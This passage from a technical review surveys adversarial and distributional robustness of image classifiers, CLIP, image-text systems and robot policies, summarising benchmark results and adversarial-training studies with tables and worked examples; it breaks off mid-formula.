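In a harder test, the network also comes from another domain. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, then applied the generators to ImageNet classifiers. The table shows how many of ResNet-50's predictions changed.

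| Perturbation | Budget of 10 levels | Budget of 32 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 18.06% | 47.21% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 22.00% | 62.17% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 31.52% | 69.05% |
| Generator trained on comics | 33.69% | 71.91% |

Every generator did better than noise, so an X-ray network and a photograph network share some weaknesses. But at 10 levels, the generator trained on X-rays beat noise by only 4 percentage points. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion come from the budget of 32 levels, an eighth of the full colour range. Random noise of that size alone changed between 40% and 61% of predictions, depending on the network.

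Later attacks crossed domains more effectively. *NAT* (2025) tested several on networks that classify bird species, aircraft types and car models. Average accuracy was 90.81% on clean images, 70.67% under Naseer and colleagues' attack and 40.94% under the new one. When the attacker could make 40 queries instead of one, accuracy fell to 12.38%, so the modest early results were partly due to the limits of the attack used.

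### One pattern for many CLIP-based models

This kind of attack matters more with CLIP because developers build other systems on its image encoder. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that would work on all of them. They computed it on ImageNet photographs with a pool of 64 public CLIP encoders and a budget of 12 levels, then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool, which came from several developers and included a SigLIP model.

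The pattern removed an average of 75.6% of zero-shot accuracy across eight datasets. This is a relative loss, so an encoder that scored 80% on clean images would fall to about 20%. The loss ranged from 57.1% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects, to 97.8% on CIFAR-100. The pattern also removed 71.8% of the encoders' accuracy in finding the right caption for a picture. With a single encoder in the pool, the average zero-shot loss was 48.4%, so drawing on many encoders helped find weaknesses they share.

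The researchers then applied the same pattern to four systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. They had not used any of these systems to create the pattern, and the systems perform tasks that CLIP doesn't, such as writing captions and answering questions. The table gives the relative loss on two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets.

| System | Captions, MSCOCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
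|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

In the zero-shot tests, the pattern carries across data, domains, models and tasks at once, as Huang and colleagues describe, but its effect on the larger systems is uneven. BLIP-2 lost more than half its performance on every dataset, while MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs.

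As with the paintings, the images used to build the attack had little effect, much less than the choice of encoders. The patterns also reflect the encoders' training data. Patterns computed on ordinary CLIP encoders resemble buildings mixed with fragments of text, while those computed on encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures look like such pictures.

### Shared features and fragile features

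Sharing features makes an attack portable, but it doesn't make the attack strong. Suppose an attacker computes a small L2 perturbation of length $\epsilon$ on network A and applies it to network B. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image, B's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\cos(g_A, g_B)\,\|g_B\|_2.$$

The cosine is high when the networks respond to the same features, and $\|g_B\|_2$ is large when B is fragile. With a cosine of 0.8, the loss rises by $8\epsilon$ if B's gradient has length 10, and by $0.8\epsilon$ if it has length 1.

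Fine-tuning can therefore pass on either fragility or robustness. Pretraining helps on a new task because the fine-tuned network can reuse existing features. If a tiny change to the image can reverse those features, an attacker can exploit them in the new task too. If small changes barely affect them, as in the adversarially pretrained networks of Hendrycks and colleagues, the fine-tuned network inherits that stability. Naseer and colleagues found further evidence that ordinary and adversarially trained networks use different features. The longer they trained a generator to attack an ordinary network, the better its attacks worked on other ordinary networks and the worse they worked on adversarially trained ones.

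None of these experiments proves that breadth itself causes fragility. Pretraining on ImageNet changes the number of images, the number of classes and the starting weights at once, and no study here compares broad and narrow pretraining on equal amounts of data. Narrow networks, such as those with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 alone, are also fragile. Some attacks work on many CLIP encoders because the encoders share weaknesses, but similar training data and objectives could explain those weaknesses, regardless of how many tasks the encoders perform.

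X-Transfer contains a hint of the opposite. Its algorithm repeatedly picks the encoders that the current pattern fools least, and the ones it picked most often included large encoders trained on very large datasets. Huang and colleagues infer that such encoders generalise better and are harder to fool. But selection frequency is only indirect evidence of robustness, and these encoders had both more parameters and more training data than most of the others.

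## Benchmark studies of image-text models under natural and adversarial change

Benchmark studies test each model, as its developers released it, under natural shifts, random corruptions and adversarial attacks. Much of this work concerns CLIP.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder $f_v$ and a text encoder $f_t$, which map images and text into the same vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The loss rewarded a high cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and a low similarity with the other 32,767 captions in the batch.

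For an image $x$, the score of class $k$, whose sentence is $s_k$, is

$$z_k(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cos\left(f_v(x), f_t(s_k)\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learned it during training, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100.

The text vectors act as a classifier's last layer, so zero-shot transfer doesn't require training a new one. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. On 16 of 27 datasets, CLIP beat a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50's features. It did poorly on satellite photographs, tumour detection and counting objects.

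An attacker who changes the image changes $f_v(x)$ but not the text vectors. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with the dog sentence and 0.24 with the cat sentence, and that $1/\tau = 100$. The scores are 27 and 24, so CLIP's odds for "dog" over "cat" are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. If the two sentences have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, rotating the image vector by less than three degrees can reverse this confident decision. Whether a faint perturbation can rotate the vector that far depends on the image encoder.

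### Effective robustness

To calculate effective robustness, which Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, researchers use models trained on ImageNet to fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right).$$

Suppose ImageNet-trained models always score 20 points lower on sketches than on ImageNet. (Real curves are not this simple.) Three new models might then compare as follows:

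| Model | ImageNet | Sketches | Predicted for sketches | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% | 50% | +12 |
| B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 48% | 40% | +8 |

Model C has more effective robustness than Model B but classifies fewer sketches correctly. Researchers therefore also report relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy under shift between two models. Compared with B, C has a relative robustness of −12 points.

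### CLIP under natural shift

Radford and colleagues tested models on seven natural shifts, including a new set of ImageNet-style photographs (ImageNetV2), sketches, artistic renditions, objects in unusual poses and video frames. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these images as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. This was a striking result in 2021 because years of work on training methods had barely improved accuracy on some of these benchmarks.

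Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels removed most of the model's effective robustness. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly on ImageNetV2 and fell by 4.7 points on renditions. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a wider range of CLIP models on ImageNet and found that the robustness advantage decreased but usually remained significant.

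Effective robustness also depends on which dataset is used as the reference. Crabbé and colleagues cite a study that added YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs, as a reference alongside ImageNet and found that CLIP models were not significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's measured advantage may therefore come from using only ImageNet, the dataset the other models were trained for, as the reference.

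### The same models under corruption and attack

Natural shift covers only unmodified images. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to three synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. They tested six versions of CLIP and compared each of four with a standard ImageNet classifier that had the same type of image network. The table shows accuracy for two of these pairs. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

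| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unmodified | 76.13% | 59.85% | 84.20% | 66.94% |
| Average of seven natural shifts | 38.1% | 47.5% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather) | 39.17% | 26.67% | 60.12% | 43.87% |
| Stylized ImageNet (replaced textures) | 20.24% | 12.71% | 36.36% | 25.76% |
| Attack computed on another network | 56.20% | 54.30% | 80.20% | 64.60% |
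| Black-box attack (NES) | 57.90% | 30.50% | 75.50% | 42.80% |
| White-box attack, one step (FGSM) | 8.30% | 5.90% | 16.10% | 6.70% |
| White-box attack, 20 steps or fewer (BIM) | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.70% | 0.00% |

CLIP was more accurate on some of the seven natural shifts, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP version of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, scored 27 points higher on renditions, 10 points higher on sketches and 2 points higher on objects in unusual poses, but lower on the other four datasets. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP improved accuracy on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but their figures support this only for the ResNets, not for the transformers. Part of the ResNet gain on ImageNet-A comes from how the dataset was built. Its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.81% on it.

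CLIP's lower scores on ImageNet-C largely reflect its lower accuracy on clean images. Corruption lowered accuracy by about 37 points for the standard ResNet-50 and 33 for its CLIP counterpart, leaving them with 51% and 45% of their clean accuracy, respectively. A larger CLIP ResNet had lower clean accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 but scored higher under corruption, at 41.39%. CLIP's broad training therefore did not produce the gain under corruption that it produced under natural shift, but it didn't make the models dramatically worse either.

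The evidence is clearer for faint random changes, which flipped CLIP's predictions about twice as often as the standard model's in all four pairs of models. CLIP nevertheless transferred better to sketches and renditions. On ImageNet-P, where AlexNet's flip rate counts as 100, the standard ResNet-50 scored 57.90 and the CLIP version 113.69. For ViT-B/16, the scores were 33.15 and 64.85.

### What the attacks add

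At 8/255, white-box attacks with many steps reduced the accuracy of both CLIP and standard models to roughly zero, so accuracy at that budget doesn't show which is more robust. The smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer is more informative. For BIM, an iterative version of FGSM, the median was 0.001 for every CLIP model (about a quarter of a colour level) and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the standard models (about half a level to one level). CLIP's lower clean accuracy may explain some of this difference, if images that a model already misclassified counted as needing no perturbation.

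The black-box attack NES, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, left the standard ResNet-50 with about three quarters of its clean accuracy and the CLIP version with half. In contrast, attacks computed on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 points and CLIP's by less than 6. This fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer best between networks with similar features. CLIP's resistance to attacks computed on a dissimilar network is little evidence that it would resist attacks computed on CLIP itself.

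The results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP as more vulnerable there too, but under NES the CLIP ResNet-50 scored 17.70% and the standard one 1.10%. Among the transformers, CLIP scored lower. The standard networks were ImageNet classifiers with a new last layer, so CIFAR-10 was outside their original training data too. One of them, ViT-B/16, kept 91.10% accuracy under BIM but 0% under DeepFool, another white-box attack, whose median perturbation was only 0.0026. This strongly suggests gradient masking, so the 91.10% is not evidence of robustness.

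Wang and colleagues also replaced CLIP's handwritten sentence templates with ones optimised for accuracy by an algorithm. This hardly changed robustness on any test. The errors were already in the image features, which new templates don't alter, just as retraining only the last layer of a fragile network doesn't alter the features it receives.

### Misleading text in the picture

CLIP learned to read words in images, probably because this helped it match images to captions across its broad web training data. An attacker can therefore mislead it by writing the name of a wrong class on a photograph.

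Wang and colleagues built a benchmark by writing a randomly chosen wrong class name at eight fixed places on every ImageNet validation image and at four places on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate is the share of images that a model assigns to the written class.

| Model | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
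| ResNet-50, standard | 68.66% | 0.03% | 13.90% | 8.16% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 22.61% | 40.42% | 0.22% | 99.40% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 80.05% | 0.02% | 67.42% | 2.10% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 45.59% | 25.07% | 9.51% | 89.84% |

Text covers part of the picture, which lowers any model's accuracy, and on tiny CIFAR-10 images it left the standard ResNet-50 barely above chance. The success rates measure how often a model chose the written class. The standard ResNet-50 rarely did, while the CLIP version almost always did. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 50.22% of the time against the largest CLIP ResNet, more often than against the smallest.

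These words are plainly visible, so they aren't small perturbations as measured by a pixel budget, and no one searched for the most damaging word or position. The attack works because CLIP can read the words, which the standard classifiers can't do.

### A test in which CLIP looked more robust

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion about small perturbations. They use CLIP and other models to judge whether computer-altered test images still show the right object, so they needed to know how easily an attacker could fool CLIP. They compared it with XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer, under what they call a quick FGSM attack, which pushed both models towards a chosen wrong class.

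| Attack step | CLIP: correct class | CLIP: wrong class | XCiT: correct class | XCiT: wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
| 40 | 40.1% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

XCiT assigned the wrong class a higher probability than the correct one by step 40, and CLIP did so between steps 60 and 80. This is weak evidence that CLIP is more robust, because CLIP started with much lower odds of the wrong class against the correct one, and the attack raised those odds more, about 240-fold compared with 40-fold for XCiT. The paper doesn't report the perturbation budget or the number of images for this test, and it notes that continuing the attack eventually changes CLIP's decision.

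The baseline also differs from the pilot study's. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models, which also fail under strong attacks. Outperforming an adversarially trained model would be far more impressive, but showing this would require a stated perturbation budget, many images and an attack strong enough to find each model's limit. CLIP is unlikely to outperform such a model, since it failed almost completely in later tests by Cui and colleagues.

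Zhang and colleagues also suggest protecting CLIP by masking its gradients, and point to its resistance to adversarial examples made for other models. The pilot study confirms some of that resistance. But NES, an attack that needs no access to gradients, still removed about a third to a half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

### Robustness follows the training data

CLIP gained a lot under natural shift but little elsewhere. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of the natural-shift result: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of language during training, the sentences used at test time and the contrastive loss.

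"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A network trained on these images with captions and another trained on them with class labels showed about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. The reverse experiment used YFCC-15M with almost no language. A network learned first from the images alone, then from labels extracted from the captions by simple word matching. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Changing the prompts or the loss brought no real gain either, and earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was the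 distribution of its training images.

Diverse training data might help by teaching features that work in unfamiliar styles, or by containing the styles that the benchmark tests. Wang and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they removed test images that closely resembled pictures in part of CLIP's training data, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet.

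Removing near-duplicates is not enough to test the idea, because the training set can still contain thousands of other sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed whole styles. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. With strict thresholds, the classifier extracted 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from 200 million images. The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on benchmarks with images of the wrong style removed.

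| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

When renditions were left out of training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stayed the same or improved slightly. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs scored roughly 40% as high on most rendition tests as models trained on random samples of the same size.

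Some transfer between styles remained. The model trained only on photographs classified renditions far better than chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Much of CLIP's apparent transfer to a new domain was performance on a domain already in its training data.

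This account implies that collecting more web data does little to protect a model against adversarial perturbations. More data can add sketches, paintings and unusual camera angles, but not perturbations that an attacker computes from a finished model, since these depend on the model's own weights. There are also too many possible perturbations to collect. Changing each value in a 224-by-224 colour image by at most 2 levels allows up to $5^{150{,}528}$ versions, a number with more than 105,000 digits. A model has to learn a rule that covers them, and training on ordinary web data does little to encourage this. Developers can instead generate attacks during training, as they do for adversarially trained CLIP variants.

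That is an inference, because Fang and colleagues and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their models. The account also fits the results on random corruptions less well, since CLIP gained little on ImageNet-C even though the web contains many blurred, dark and heavily compressed photographs. Perhaps such images are still too rare, or too few of their captions name what they show.

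### Robot policies under changed conditions

More recent tests concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many build on pretrained image-text models. A standard benchmark, LIBERO, gives them 40 simulated tasks, such as picking up a named object. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed these tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The full LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 variants, as *DIVA* (2026) describes, and its standard protocol allows training only on the original demonstrations.

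Of these changes, sensor noise and blur are the closest to surface perturbations, because they leave the scene and the correct movement unchanged. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room, and starting the arm in a different position requires a different movement. The table gives success rates for six of the policies and the average over all ten.

| Policy | Original | Sensor noise | Lighting | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
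|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| Average of all ten | 90.6% | 50.8% | 61.0% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

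The often-quoted falls from 95% to below 30% come mainly from the large changes in the last two columns. But noise alone also lowered success rates by 40 points on average, and success on the original tasks poorly predicted which models would drop most. For example, UniVLA and π0 scored within a point of each other on the original tasks but were 54 points apart under perturbation.

Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-fast. Performance dropped least for these two models under noise, which is some evidence that varied data helps with small random changes. However, the comparison isn't controlled, and π0 did worse than eight of the other nine policies when the robot arm started from a different position. Hardware also mattered, as OpenVLA-OFT scored 25 points higher under noise with a wrist camera than without one.

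Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but further tests suggest that this was because OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored them. With the instruction deleted, it still completed most of the tasks that involve picking out an object. When the instruction named tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success in such tasks fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original target. A policy that ignores its instructions is unaffected by rephrasing, just as a constant classifier is unaffected by changes to its input.

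Newer policies handle small visual changes much better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one whose success rate fell by 0.5 points under sensor noise and 1.6 under changed lighting, but dropped from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera was moved. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded 84.0% of the time under noise, 98.3% under changed lighting and 69.7% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success on the original tasks, but 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. High scores on these tests show robustness to random changes but not to attacks, because nobody searched for the most damaging noise.

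*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blur, misleading instructions and delayed movements, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Averages can hide large differences between policies and between strengths of disturbance. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67.0% of its original success rate at mild strength, 35.6% at medium and 0.5% at strong, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three.

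TBD-VLA's flat result casts doubt on the size of the effect. If blur caused the whole loss, stronger blur should usually do more damage, so something else in the disturbed runs may have contributed. The two benchmarks also give different results for lighting. π0.5 lost 0.8 points under lighting changes on LIBERO-Plus, while brightness changes in the tests by Chen and colleagues cut its success by 23%. The benchmarks use different lighting changes and test procedures, so the gap doesn't show which figure is closer to what a robot would experience outside the simulator.

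## Training experiments: what adversarial training does to transfer

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of robustness on transfer. A stronger test is to change one property through training and then measure the other. Researchers train two copies of a network on the same images, one normally and one with adversarial training, and then compare them on other datasets. The experiments with extra tasks instead broadened the training and measured robustness.

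### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise $R_{\text{adv}}$, the average worst-case loss, in place of the ordinary average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Each training step approximates this in two stages. An attack such as PGD searches for a perturbation of each image that raises the current network's loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The search has to start again for every batch because the network keeps changing. With ten steps of PGD, one update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

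For a linear model with output $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the first-order estimate of an attack's effect is exact. An attacker who can change the input by at most $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $\|w\|_q$ is the L2 norm for an L2 attacker and the L1 norm for an L-infinity attacker. Adversarial training therefore pushes a linear model towards weights that are small in that norm.

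### Robust networks often transfer better

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks often transfer better than normally trained ones. They do so despite having lower ImageNet accuracy, which usually predicts worse transfer. The researchers trained four ResNet designs on ImageNet, both normally and against L2 perturbations of various maximum sizes. They then transferred the networks to 12 other image datasets, either by training a linear classifier on the frozen network's features or by fine-tuning every layer. The table shows the best clean accuracy each kind of network reached on six of the datasets, and the average over all 12.

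| Dataset | Frozen: ordinary | Frozen: robust | Fine-tuned: ordinary | Fine-tuned: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.31% | 95.53% | 97.63% | 98.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.14% | 81.08% | 85.99% | 89.04% |
| Aircraft | 38.69% | 44.14% | 86.57% | 86.24% |
| Cars | 44.63% | 50.67% | 91.52% | 91.48% |
| Food | 65.79% | 69.26% | 88.64% | 89.12% |
| Flowers | 91.90% | 91.84% | 97.04% | 97.21% |
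| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.5% | 86.5% | 87.3% |

The robust networks did better on 11 of the 12 datasets with frozen layers and on 10 with full fine-tuning. The average gain was 5.1 points with frozen layers but only 0.8 with full fine-tuning. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the gain with frozen layers.

The comparison also favours the robust networks somewhat, because Salman and colleagues tried several attack budgets and kept the best for each dataset, while ordinary training has no budget to choose. This selection could explain part of the gains of less than a point, but not the gains of 14 and 21 points. The same caution applies to object detection, where the best of 12 robust networks scored 53.87 on the VOC dataset and the single ordinary network scored 52.80.

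All these figures are for unmodified images. After ordinary fine-tuning of every layer, a robust network may transfer well but lose its robustness, as Davchev and colleagues' networks did.

Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy. To check this, they trained six architectures with the L2 budget fixed at 3, which is about the size of a 2-level change to every colour value in a 224-by-224 image. The robust versions scored 11 to 21 points lower on ImageNet than the ordinary ones, but 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. Higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy among both the robust networks ($R^2 = 0.97$) and the ordinary ones ($R^2 = 0.79$).

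The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, while budgets about a tenth as large tended to work better for the other datasets. This may be because some tasks depend on fine detail. If two classes differ only in the brightness of a single pixel, and that difference is smaller than the training budget, the network has learned to ignore changes of that size and can't separate the classes.

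As a rough test of this idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed fine detail. Transfer to every dataset then varied with the perturbation budget much as it had for the CIFAR datasets. Low resolution may therefore explain much of the large gain on CIFAR.

Utrera and colleagues also found better transfer in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2021), especially when the new task had little data. They observed that adversarial training made networks retain shapes more than textures. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset they considered than networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, where texture is no guide to the class.

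### When robust networks rely on the background

Adversarial training can also make transfer worse. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that it can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, such as the water behind a bird, which accompany the correct answer in the training data but don't determine it. The paper distinguishes these from core features, such as the bird's shape, which do determine the answer.

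Their theory concerns linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Let $s(w)^2$ be the ordinary expected squared error of a model with weights $w$. Under attack, the expected squared error becomes

$$(1-c^2)\,s(w)^2 + \left(c\,s(w) + \epsilon\|w\|_q\right)^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80.$$

The best model gives spurious features no weight when there is no attacker, because the core features already contain everything useful. Under attack, the term $\epsilon\|w\|_q$ can make it worthwhile to spread some of the weight to the spurious features.

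Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature take nearly the same values. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and its predictions hardly change. Splitting the weight lowers the L2 norm from 1 to 0.71, so an L2 attacker can shift the output 29% less. The sum of the absolute weights is 1 either way, so splitting the weight doesn't protect against an L-infinity attacker.

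The L-infinity result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives nearly the same predictions, and either attacker can shift the output only a third as far. Against L-infinity attacks, adversarial training therefore favours a spurious feature only if small perturbations disturb it less than they disturb the core features.

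This protection comes with lower accuracy when the spurious feature stops matching the label. Similarly, in the three-domain example, adversarial training in domain A produced a classifier that scored 5% in domain C.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five L2 and five L-infinity budgets. They used ImageNet-9, a test set of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, which come either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network depends on the background. Nine of the ten L2 networks had a larger drop than the normally trained network of the same design. For a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained one. Only five of the ten L-infinity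 networks had a larger drop, which is no more than would be expected by chance.

Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, gave similar results. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer on images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when the background didn't match.

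Moayeri and colleagues also compared the accuracy of robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual places and positions. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for both, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for robust networks. They attribute this to spurious features, since the noise and blur in ImageNet-C leave the background in place, while ObjectNet changes it.

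The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy is a weak control for the robust networks' lower ImageNet accuracy. If every network lost 40 points on ObjectNet, one with 76% ImageNet accuracy would keep 47% of it and one with 60% would keep 33%, even if both relied on the background equally. Tests that swap backgrounds are better evidence of that reliance.

A spurious feature can make a network more robust to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint gave a clue to the class. Stronger clues led to higher accuracy under attack, as long as the tint still matched the classes at test time. This weakens the common claim that networks are vulnerable to attack because they use spurious features. Whether a spurious feature makes a network vulnerable depends on how easily a small perturbation can change that feature.

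Later theory gives reason to be less pessimistic about the L-infinity result. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) fitted a linear classifier to data with one core and one spurious feature, adversarially perturbed the data against that classifier, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. When the spurious correlation in the training data was only moderate, small L-infinity perturbations often made the second classifier more accurate on data without that correlation. With a strong correlation, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. L2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit.

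A simple example may help explain why. Suppose both features have a mean one unit from zero, and the spurious one points to the correct class in 60% of examples. Averaged over all examples, the core feature points 1 unit towards the correct class and the spurious feature only 0.2. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 removes a tenth of the core feature's average signal but half of the spurious feature's. If the spurious feature points to the correct class in 95% of examples and has a mean three units from zero, its average signal is 2.7 units, and the same perturbation removes only about 4% of it.

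Wang, Pan and Wang found the same pattern when they replaced their two-stage procedure with standard adversarial training. Their experiments used only linear classifiers and artificial data with two features. It is hard to measure how clearly a real feature such as a background separates the classes, so the theory doesn't yet predict which image datasets will benefit.

### How both results can hold

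Salman and colleagues trained each new classifier on labelled images from the new dataset, so it could learn which robust features were useful there. Moayeri and colleagues tested what happens when a correlation holds in training but not in testing. They also retrained the last layer for Waterbirds, but the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, so training rarely penalised the layer for using the background.

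Small perturbation budgets worked best on most of Salman and colleagues' datasets, but reliance on backgrounds generally grew with the budget. A developer with labelled data from the new domain might therefore benefit from a mildly robust pretrained network, while one who deploys a strongly robust network unchanged in new surroundings might get worse results.

### Making CLIP robust without narrowing it

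Adversarial fine-tuning can harm CLIP more than an ImageNet classifier because users apply CLIP to classes it never saw as labelled examples. Its text vectors act as the last layer, so fine-tuning that moves the image vectors can reduce accuracy on datasets the developer never checked. In *Navigating the Trade-off*, a survey of defences for models like CLIP, Xu and Sun (2025) report that standard adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's robustness there, but its accuracy on 15 other datasets collapsed.

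The survey's explanation is that standard adversarial training uses class labels without reference to the text encoder, so nothing keeps images aligned with their descriptions. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Let $f_v$ be the image encoder, and let $t_k$ be CLIP's text vector for ImageNet class $k$, which stays fixed. For an image $x$ of class $y$, TeCoA minimises

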